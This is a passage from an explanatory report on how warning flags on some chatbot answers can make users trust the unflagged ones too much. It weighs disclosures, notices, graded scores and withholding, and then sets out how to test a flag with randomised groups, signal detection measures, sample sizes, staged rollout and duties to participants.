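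Readers may also misunderstand what a disclosure is about. Some health claims on American food labels come with a disclaimer about the strength of the evidence. *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* cites research in which most consumers took such claims as information about the quality of the product. Chatbot users might similarly take a miss rate as a measure of the chatbot rather than of the check.

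If the disclosure were behind a link, many of the people who need it probably wouldn't read it. When DeVerna and colleagues let participants choose whether to open each fact-check, about half opened nearly all of them (37 of 40 on average), while the rest opened seven or eight. Advertising can also undermine a disclosure. Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as already vetted invites users to treat its output as checked.

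The disclosure can identify the checker as software. In Horne's experiment, warnings attributed to AI had the clearest advantage among readers who distrusted news organisations. Every false post in the experiment had a label, so the results can't show whether naming an AI checker also makes a missing flag more reassuring.

### Standing notices

Many chatbots show the same notice under every conversation, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." The notice is easy to add and covers harmful answers that the flags miss as well as those they catch. It may lower a user's opinion of the chatbot, but it doesn't change how much a missing flag reassures them.

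Suppose the notice lowers a user's prior trust from 90% to 85%. In a product without flags, trust falls by five points. But if the user assumes that a flagger catches 95% of harmful answers, trust in an unflagged answer falls only from 99.4% to 99.1%, so the notice loses nearly all of its effect.

Reminders to verify AI advice have mixed results even without flags. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 people answered difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw AI advice, often wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the reasoning questions, people who saw the reminder followed good advice 71% of the time, compared with 66% for those who didn't, and resisted bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44%. Together, these differences were a significant improvement in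 telling good advice from bad. The reminder led to no such improvement on the jar estimates.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases and then showed them ChatGPT's argument for the other diagnosis. The students switched 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% with one. The title is a bit strong for this result, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have had a large effect in either direction. The students also rarely switched even without the warning, which left little switching for it to reduce.

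Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They describe a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

It is hard to tell how many people notice a standing disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* varied the position and boldness of disclaimers for 52 people, whose average ratings of the disclaimers' influence ranged from 3.23 to 3.40 out of 5. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so these ratings are poor evidence that anyone noticed the disclaimers.

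*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 116 people at a German university who used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot. The university's chatbot warned about hallucinations only on its login page. People trusted it more than ChatGPT and reported fewer hallucinations from it. The lack of a warning during the chat may be one reason, but the university's logo on the chatbot may be another.

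Little evidence suggests that standing notices make people distrust sound chatbot answers. The reminder in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* did not significantly reduce the use of good advice on either task, and the notice that Nahar and colleagues tested did not significantly change ratings of genuine answers. In an experiment by Clayton and colleagues, however, a general warning lowered belief in true headlines, so the risk may be greater with news.

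Disclaimers that the model writes itself have largely disappeared from medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patients' questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For medical images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, though that average is hard to reconcile with its figures of 26% to 69% for one 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers used the developers' interfaces, so the results don't cover notices that an app adds on screen.

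Even at their peak, these disclaimers worked more like incomplete flags than standing notices. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, put one on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions. Someone who had seen several disclaimers could reasonably have thought that an answer about combining two drugs was safer because it had none. A notice that the product adds to every answer avoids this problem and is a sensible minimum, but a team shouldn't expect it to offset the implied truth effect.

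It also may not protect the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Graded scores

With a yes-or-no flag, users can't tell an answer that narrowly passed from one that passed easily. In the audit example, some unflagged answers have a 30% risk and others 1.5%. A product could instead show each answer's estimated risk, or sort answers into high, medium and low risk.

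The closest tests marked individual words. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one group saw advice with words highlighted in red where the model was uncertain and in pink where it was slightly uncertain. On the reasoning questions, this group resisted bad advice 62% of the time, compared with 44% without highlights. It also followed good advice less often, 52% compared with 66%, though that difference was not significant. People with highlights took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. The colours showed the model's confidence in its choice of words, which is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. Highlights based on a better measure might work better.

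A 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of an AI's explanations to its real confidence. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this narrowed the gap between how accurate users thought the AI was and how accurate it actually was.

If the product shows a graded score such as "1.5% risk", about 15 in 1,000 answers with that score should turn out to be harmful, and an audit can check this. But scores that are accurate on average can still be wrong for a whole topic. The flagger with outdated documents would give a low risk score to an answer with the wrong notice period. That score would act as a pass mark, and its apparent precision might reassure the tenant more than seeing no score would.

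Graded scores probably suit trained reviewers best. A customer service agent with 50 drafts could start with the riskiest and work down, and would have time to learn what the scores mean. For occasional users, two or three levels are probably enough, with a separate "not assessed" label for topics where the scores are unreliable.

### Withholding or correcting the answer

A product can also block or rewrite an answer that fails the check, so users never see the harmful version. They then see fewer flags, or none, and have less reason to infer anything from a missing one.

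In the worked case, users of the flagged product accept 38 of every 100 harmful answers. If the product silently withheld the 60 harmful answers it caught, and users still checked half of what they saw, they would accept 20. But users may learn from advertising or from refusals that the product filters its answers, and conclude that the answers they see are safe. If they then checked only 20% of answers, they would accept 32, which is still fewer than 38, but the implied truth effect would occur even without flags. Break-even coverage would be about 38%, not much lower than the 43% for flags.

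Withholding flagged answers also keeps harmless ones from users. In the example, the product would withhold 45 harmless answers, 43% of everything it withheld. If it showed them with a flag instead, users could read them and decide to trust them anyway. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in true headlines fell by about 13 percentage points when ChatGPT wrongly judged them to be false, so many people who would have believed them still did.

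Rewriting the answer keeps more of its value, but the new version can contain new errors. If the chatbot rewrote all 105 flagged answers and 10% of the new versions were harmful, the same flagger would miss about four of the harmful ones. The real number would probably be higher, because questions that produce one bad answer tend to be difficult.

Withholding is therefore best for severe harms and for cases where the flagger is rarely wrong, such as instructions for making a weapon. For an answer that may contain an outdated fee, a flag or a correction that shows what changed is usually better. A product can do both, with a high threshold for withholding and a lower one for flagging. No experiment seems to have measured how withholding affects trust in the answers that remain.

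### When users have stopped looking

Most of these options work by changing what users believe about an unflagged answer, so they will do little for the busy agent who reads only flagged drafts and will skip more careful wording on the others.

Making answers easier to check is more likely to help. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong AI answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. A link from each unflagged draft to the paragraph it relies on could let the agent check a notice period in seconds. But citations also reassure people who never open them. For high-stakes work, a required review of some unflagged drafts is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent deciding to look.

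| Option | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pass marks | Removed the effect for headlines; untested with classifiers that miss harmful answers | The mark endorses the misses |
| "Not assessed" | Untested; "unsure" verdicts raised belief in false headlines | Users take it as mild approval, or stop seeing it |
| Coverage disclosure | One explanation did not prevent the effect; describing an AI's weak spots helped in other tasks | Users misread it or never open it |
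| Standing notice | Mixed results in products without flags | Little effect on users who trust the check |
| Graded scores | Highlighted words reduced reliance on bad advice, and perhaps on good advice | False precision on topics the flagger can't judge |
| Withholding or correcting | Untested for this side effect | Loss of harmless answers; users may assume the rest are safe |
| Sources on unflagged answers | Reduced reliance on wrong answers | Reassures people who don't open them |

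## How to test a flag for this side effect

A team can run an experiment to learn how its own users will react to flags, which it can't learn from studies of headlines and images. The design below is for a flagger like the one in the running example, with 60% coverage and a 5% false flag rate.

### Four groups, the same answers

Each participant sees 25 of the chatbot's answers, 5 harmful and 20 harmless, and decides whether to rely on each one. The survey software assigns participants to four groups at random.

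| Group | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, unflagged | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Flags | 3 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Flags and a coverage disclosure | 3 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Three states | 3 | 2 (1 marked "not assessed") | 1 | 19 (3 marked "not assessed") |

A fifth of these answers are harmful, twice the share in the running example, so that each participant sees enough misses. This raises the residual risk to 9.5% (2 of 21), so any risk figure in the disclosure has to describe the test answers, not the product. Many more than 25 answers would probably tire people. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* used 24 posts, and much longer sets became monotonous in its early tests.

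The team should rotate which harmful answers go unflagged. If the five are A to E, one version of the survey leaves A and B unflagged, the next leaves B and C, and so on to E and A, so each answer goes unflagged for 40% of participants. Without rotation, the missed answers might be more convincing than the flagged ones, and break-even coverage is only meaningful if the effects on missed and flagged answers are measured on similar answers. Comparing the missed answers with the same answers in the no-flag group would be fair even without rotation.

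Rotation makes the misses random, which a real flagger's misses are not. The set should therefore include harmful answers that an audit found the flagger missed. The team should also report results for those answers separately. If the three-state display marks whole topics as "not assessed", those marks can't rotate.

A team that wants to know why a disclosure works could add a group that sees a neutral message in the same place. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* included such a group, whose banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human.

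### Why one group isn't enough

The test needs a control group that sees no flags. Showing everyone flags would be cheaper, but comparing flagged answers with unflagged ones mixes the warning effect with the implied truth effect. In the second headline study by Pennycook and colleagues, willingness to share was 20 points lower for false headlines with a "FALSE" stamp than for those without one. Only by comparison with a group that saw no stamps can we tell that about 14 of those points came from the warning effect and 6 from the implied truth effect. If that group had been as willing to share false headlines as the other group was to share unstamped ones, the same 20-point gap would have come entirely from the warning effect.

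Comparing the same users before and after flags launch is also unreliable, because trust can change for other reasons. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants in every condition rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions. A team that launched flags during that time might have blamed the flags for the rise.

People can infer little from a missing flag until they have seen a flag, so the survey could put a flagged answer among the first three and leave those three out of the analysis in every group. Pawelczyk and colleagues planned to show a labelled image that early but dropped the idea because of technical limits and lack of time.

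### What to measure

The main outcome is whether the participant accepts the answer after any checking. The team should report acceptance separately for harmful answers that the flag missed and for harmless unflagged answers. The side effect is a rise in acceptance of the harmful answers, while a rise for the harmless ones is mostly a benefit.

The next outcome to measure is whether people check the AI's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and used a browser extension to log the pages they opened. Only 1% of the pages they visited outside AI tools came from links the chatbot supplied, so counting clicks on its citations would have missed nearly all the checking.

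People can also open a page and still miss the error. In the same study, people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but people who did more ordinary web searching were not. Some participants always checked and others never did, so flags may change the behaviour of only those who check sometimes.

Checking takes time, which limits how much one session can cover. People spent about 20 minutes on average on the six questions. The 24 posts in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* took a median of 10 minutes because people only had to judge them. A team could have people judge the full set in a quick survey and spread a smaller study of checking over several sessions.

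The team also needs to be careful about whom it excludes. Yazan and colleagues removed people who gave the chatbot's answer every time and finished in under five minutes. That is a sensible way to catch careless participants, but in a test of flags it could remove the people whom the flags had made too trusting. Attention checks that don't depend on whether participants accept the chatbot's answers are safer.

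A trust rating can't replace these measures. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that researchers often assume people check less when they trust more, but that the studies it reviews did not test this in everyday chatbot use. Blanchard and colleagues likewise treat scepticism, checking and reliance as separate outcomes in their review.

After the last answer, the survey should ask what a missing flag means, with "it could be either" as an option alongside "checked and passed" and "not checked". It should then ask for two estimates:

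- Out of 100 harmful answers, how many would this check flag?
- Out of 100 answers without a flag, how many are harmful?

The first question shows whether people overestimate coverage, and the second measures their excess trust. Someone who answers 4 in this test trusts an unflagged answer at 96%, when about 90.5% is warranted. These questions have to come last because they would remind people that the flagger misses things.

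### Trusting everything more, or judging worse

If flags raise acceptance of the harmful answers they miss from 50% to 60%, people may have become more willing to accept any answer, or they may have become worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. A count of correct judgments can't show which happened. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* notes that someone who believes everything can get the same score as someone who believes nothing.

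Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates them with two measures. Let H be the share of harmless answers that people accept and FA the share of harmful answers that they accept. (FA stands for "false alarm", because the theory treats harmless answers as the signal.) The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart, is

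d' = z(H) − z(FA)

Response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject, is

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2

A higher d' means people judge answers better, and a lower c means they accept answers more readily. The table covers only unflagged answers and shows two ways acceptance of harmful ones could rise to 60%.

| | Harmless answers accepted (H) | Harmful answers accepted (FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
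| No flags | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Flags: people trust everything more | 86% | 60% | 0.83 | −0.67 |
| Flags: people judge worse | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | −0.42 |

In the second row, people can still tell harmful answers from harmless ones about as well as before, but they accept more of both. Some of that shift is warranted. In the third row, people have lost most of their ability to spot harmful answers, perhaps because they read unflagged answers less carefully. Better information about the flag's coverage might help in the second row's case but probably wouldn't in the third's.

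Real results may show some of each. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* found that labels made people judge slightly worse, with an average d' of 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. It found no detectable difference in c, so the labels don't seem to have made people more trusting overall.

With only two missed answers per participant, many people will accept both or neither. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, d' and c can't be calculated for those people individually. The team should instead estimate d' and c for each group with a single probit model that has terms for participants and answers.

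If people answer on a rating scale, the gap between their average ratings also depends on how they use the scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled people who rate true and false news from 1 to 7. Among people equally able to tell the two apart, the gap was 1.0 when they used the whole scale and 2.2 when they mostly chose 1 or 7. Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve, which plots acceptance of true items against acceptance of false ones at every possible cut-off. This area hardly changed. A yes-or-no question avoids the problem and is easier to turn into break-even coverage.

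These measures are practical on a large scale. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues used them to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that training people to recognise manipulation improved their discrimination without increasing response bias.

### How many people

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that labels on some images raised ratings of unlabelled ones by 0.057 standard deviations. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 at the usual 5% significance level, with one measurement per person, each group needs

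2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 4,400 people

That is about 17,500 people for four groups. Collecting several ratings from each person reduces the number, but not in proportion, because one person's ratings tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is r, then m ratings per person multiply the required number by [1 + (m − 1)r]/m. With a correlation of 0.2, two ratings per person reduce the number per group from 4,400 to about 2,600. Because the no-flag group rates all five harmful answers without flags, the number falls further, to about 2,100 per group. Testing harmless answers requires only about 1,000 people per group, since each participant rates at least 19 unflagged ones.

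A small test can therefore easily detect a rise in trust for harmless answers and miss the one for harmful answers. This may be why Pawelczyk and colleagues couldn't establish a rise for unlabelled fakes, since they based their sample size on effects of 15 percentage points.

However, the team may not need to detect an effect this small. If people accept half of all harmful answers without flags, 0.06 standard deviations is about 3 percentage points. With a warning effect of 40 points, the flags would break even at about 7% coverage, far below the flagger's 60%. A few hundred people per group would probably be enough to rule out a side effect that makes the flags harmful overall. The larger sample matters if the team wants to claim that the side effect is close to zero, or if the product has so many users that 3 points would mean a lot of harm.

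### How many answers

Adding participants can't make up for testing too few answers. Suppose a missing flag raises acceptance of the average harmful answer by 10 points, but the rise varies between answers with a standard deviation of 5 points. With only five harmful answers, the choice of answers alone leaves a margin of error of about 4 points either way, even with a million participants. With 50 harmful answers, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. The team could make ten sets of 25 answers and show each set equally often in all four groups.

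The analysis also has to allow for differences between answers. Pennycook and colleagues had planned to average each participant's ratings and compare the groups, but learned that this can give biased results. Averaging treats the chosen headlines as the only ones of interest, so a quirk of a few headlines can look like a general effect. The researchers switched to standard errors that allow for differences between headlines as well as participants, and reported that their original method gave similar results. A mixed model with random effects for participants and answers also allows for both kinds of difference, and it should let the effect of flags vary between answers.

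### A decision rule fixed in advance

An experiment with four groups and several outcomes will usually contain something encouraging, so the team should write down its rule before it sees the data. For this flagger, the rule could be to launch a display only if it meets two conditions:

- The top of the range for break-even coverage is below the bottom of the range for audited coverage, here 49%.
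- The top of the range for average excess trust is no higher than 3 percentage points.

Suppose participants react to plain flags as in the earlier worked case, so break-even coverage is 43%. With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error would run from about 40% to 46%, or somewhat wider after allowing for differences between answers. Plain flags therefore narrowly meet the first condition. But if participants think on average that only 4 in 100 unflagged answers are harmful, they have 5.5 points of excess trust, and plain flags fail the second condition.

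Suppose that with the disclosure, participants accept 70% of the missed answers instead of 80% and estimate that 8 in 100 unflagged answers are harmful. Break-even coverage falls to 33% and excess trust to 1.5 points, so the team can launch the flags with the disclosure. For the three-state display, the team would have to calculate excess trust separately for unmarked and "not assessed" answers, because they carry different risks.

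The 3-point limit is a judgment, and a medical product might want a stricter one. Because an average can hide a group of users who trust too much, the team could also limit the share of participants who estimate the risk at less than half its true level. It should apply the whole rule separately to serious kinds of harm and to each main group of users. It should also decide beforehand what to do if the ranges overlap, such as running a larger test.

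### From a survey to real users

Survey participants have less at stake than a tenant in a real dispute, and they know that someone is studying their judgment. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* told participants that their task was to identify false claims, and participants were more inclined to reject claims than to accept them. People who use a chatbot to get something done are probably less suspicious.

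Online panels also leave out some of the users who may need flags most. In the German image study, people aged 55 to 64 made up 1.8% of the sample but 9% of the country's Instagram users. A single session also can't show how users respond once they are used to flags.

The company could fill some of these gaps with a staged release, showing flags to a random 10% of users first, then to half, then to everyone. At the first two stages, it could compare users with and without flags. It should randomise users rather than answers, because a user who sees any flags may draw conclusions from unflagged answers. Where colleagues share answers, it should randomise whole teams.

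The flagger has to run silently for users who don't see flags, so that the company knows which of their answers the flagger would have left unflagged and can compare the two groups. Auditors then label a random sample of those answers in both groups, and the company compares how often users relied on the harmful ones. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% requires about 385 missed harmful answers per group. At a residual risk of 4.5%, auditors would have to read about 8,600 unflagged answers per group to find that many.

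Usage logs are cheaper but less complete. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used automatic classifiers to look for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude. When Claude produced output such as a document or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation. Anthropic warns that they may have checked elsewhere, for example by running the code. A difference in visible checking between randomised groups is still useful evidence, as long as flags don't move the checking somewhere the logs don't cover.

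### Whether people check less over time

No published field study seems to have examined how warnings on some AI answers affect how much people rely on the rest. Studies of people who use AI repeatedly give some reason for concern, though none tested harm flags.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about news videos in three rounds. Some had an AI assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave mostly false answers in the third. People with an assistant watched less of the video and relied on the AI alone more often as the rounds went on. In the third round, those with the deceptive assistant who hadn't watched the relevant part got only about 20% of answers right, yet average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5. A minority became suspicious. For short videos, people checked the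 AI against the video in 15.7% of cases with the deceptive assistant and 7.9% with the helpful one.

All of that happened in one session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks and classed 14 of them (21%) as having drifted from making their own judgments to passively accepting the AI's. One described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a six-month survey at an academic institute, where 95.7% of respondents used AI daily by the third wave. The paper argues that checking answers had replaced producing them as the bottleneck. Both studies rely on self-reports, and the second had no comparison group.

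People can check less beforehand and still oversee an AI. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it slightly more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is harder to do with a chatbot's answer about a notice period, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

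After release, the company should track how often users in both groups check unflagged answers each week, for as long as the comparison lasts. If checking falls equally in both groups, users are probably just getting used to the chatbot. If it falls faster among those who see flags, the implied truth effect may be growing, and the company should repeat the experiment with experienced users. The company also needs to keep auditing unflagged answers, because a level of checking that was safe at 60% coverage may not be safe if coverage drops to 40%.

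When an audit finds a harmful answer that the flag missed, the company should tell everyone who received it and give them the correct information, so that users can learn from the miss. It can then see whether those users check answers more often afterwards, and for how long. It shouldn't withhold these corrections from some users to create a comparison group.

### Duties to participants and users

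Some participants will believe the harmful answers they see, so the team has to correct those answers before anyone leaves, including people who quit halfway. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* offers a good model. Its participants finished on a page that identified the false posts and linked to a fact-check for each. Møller and colleagues told participants only that the assistant might have given them false information. A general warning is weaker protection for someone who has just read a wrong notice period and may remember it as right.

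Consent forms should say that some answers contain errors, even though this will make participants more careful than usual. The team should leave out answers, such as wrong drug doses, that could cause serious injury if someone acted on them before reading the correction. The team can test the same display with less dangerous errors.

Live users haven't agreed to be misled, so a company should never plant harmful answers in their conversations. It can plant known errors among the drafts that its customer service agents review, if the agents have consented and the system stops those drafts from reaching customers.

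When the silent flagger detects a harmful answer for a user in the no-flag group, the company has a warning and chooses not to show it. That is indefensible for dangerous answers, so the company should either show everyone the warning or withhold the answer. It can still compare different disclosures or three-state displays, because every group in those comparisons sees the same warnings.

For milder errors, a short comparison with a no-flag group is easier to justify. The team must be unsure whether flags help, and the no-flag group must get at least the protection it had before. An independent reviewer should be able to stop the comparison early. Once the results show that flags reduce harm, the company should give them to everyone, even if a longer comparison would measure the side effect more precisely.
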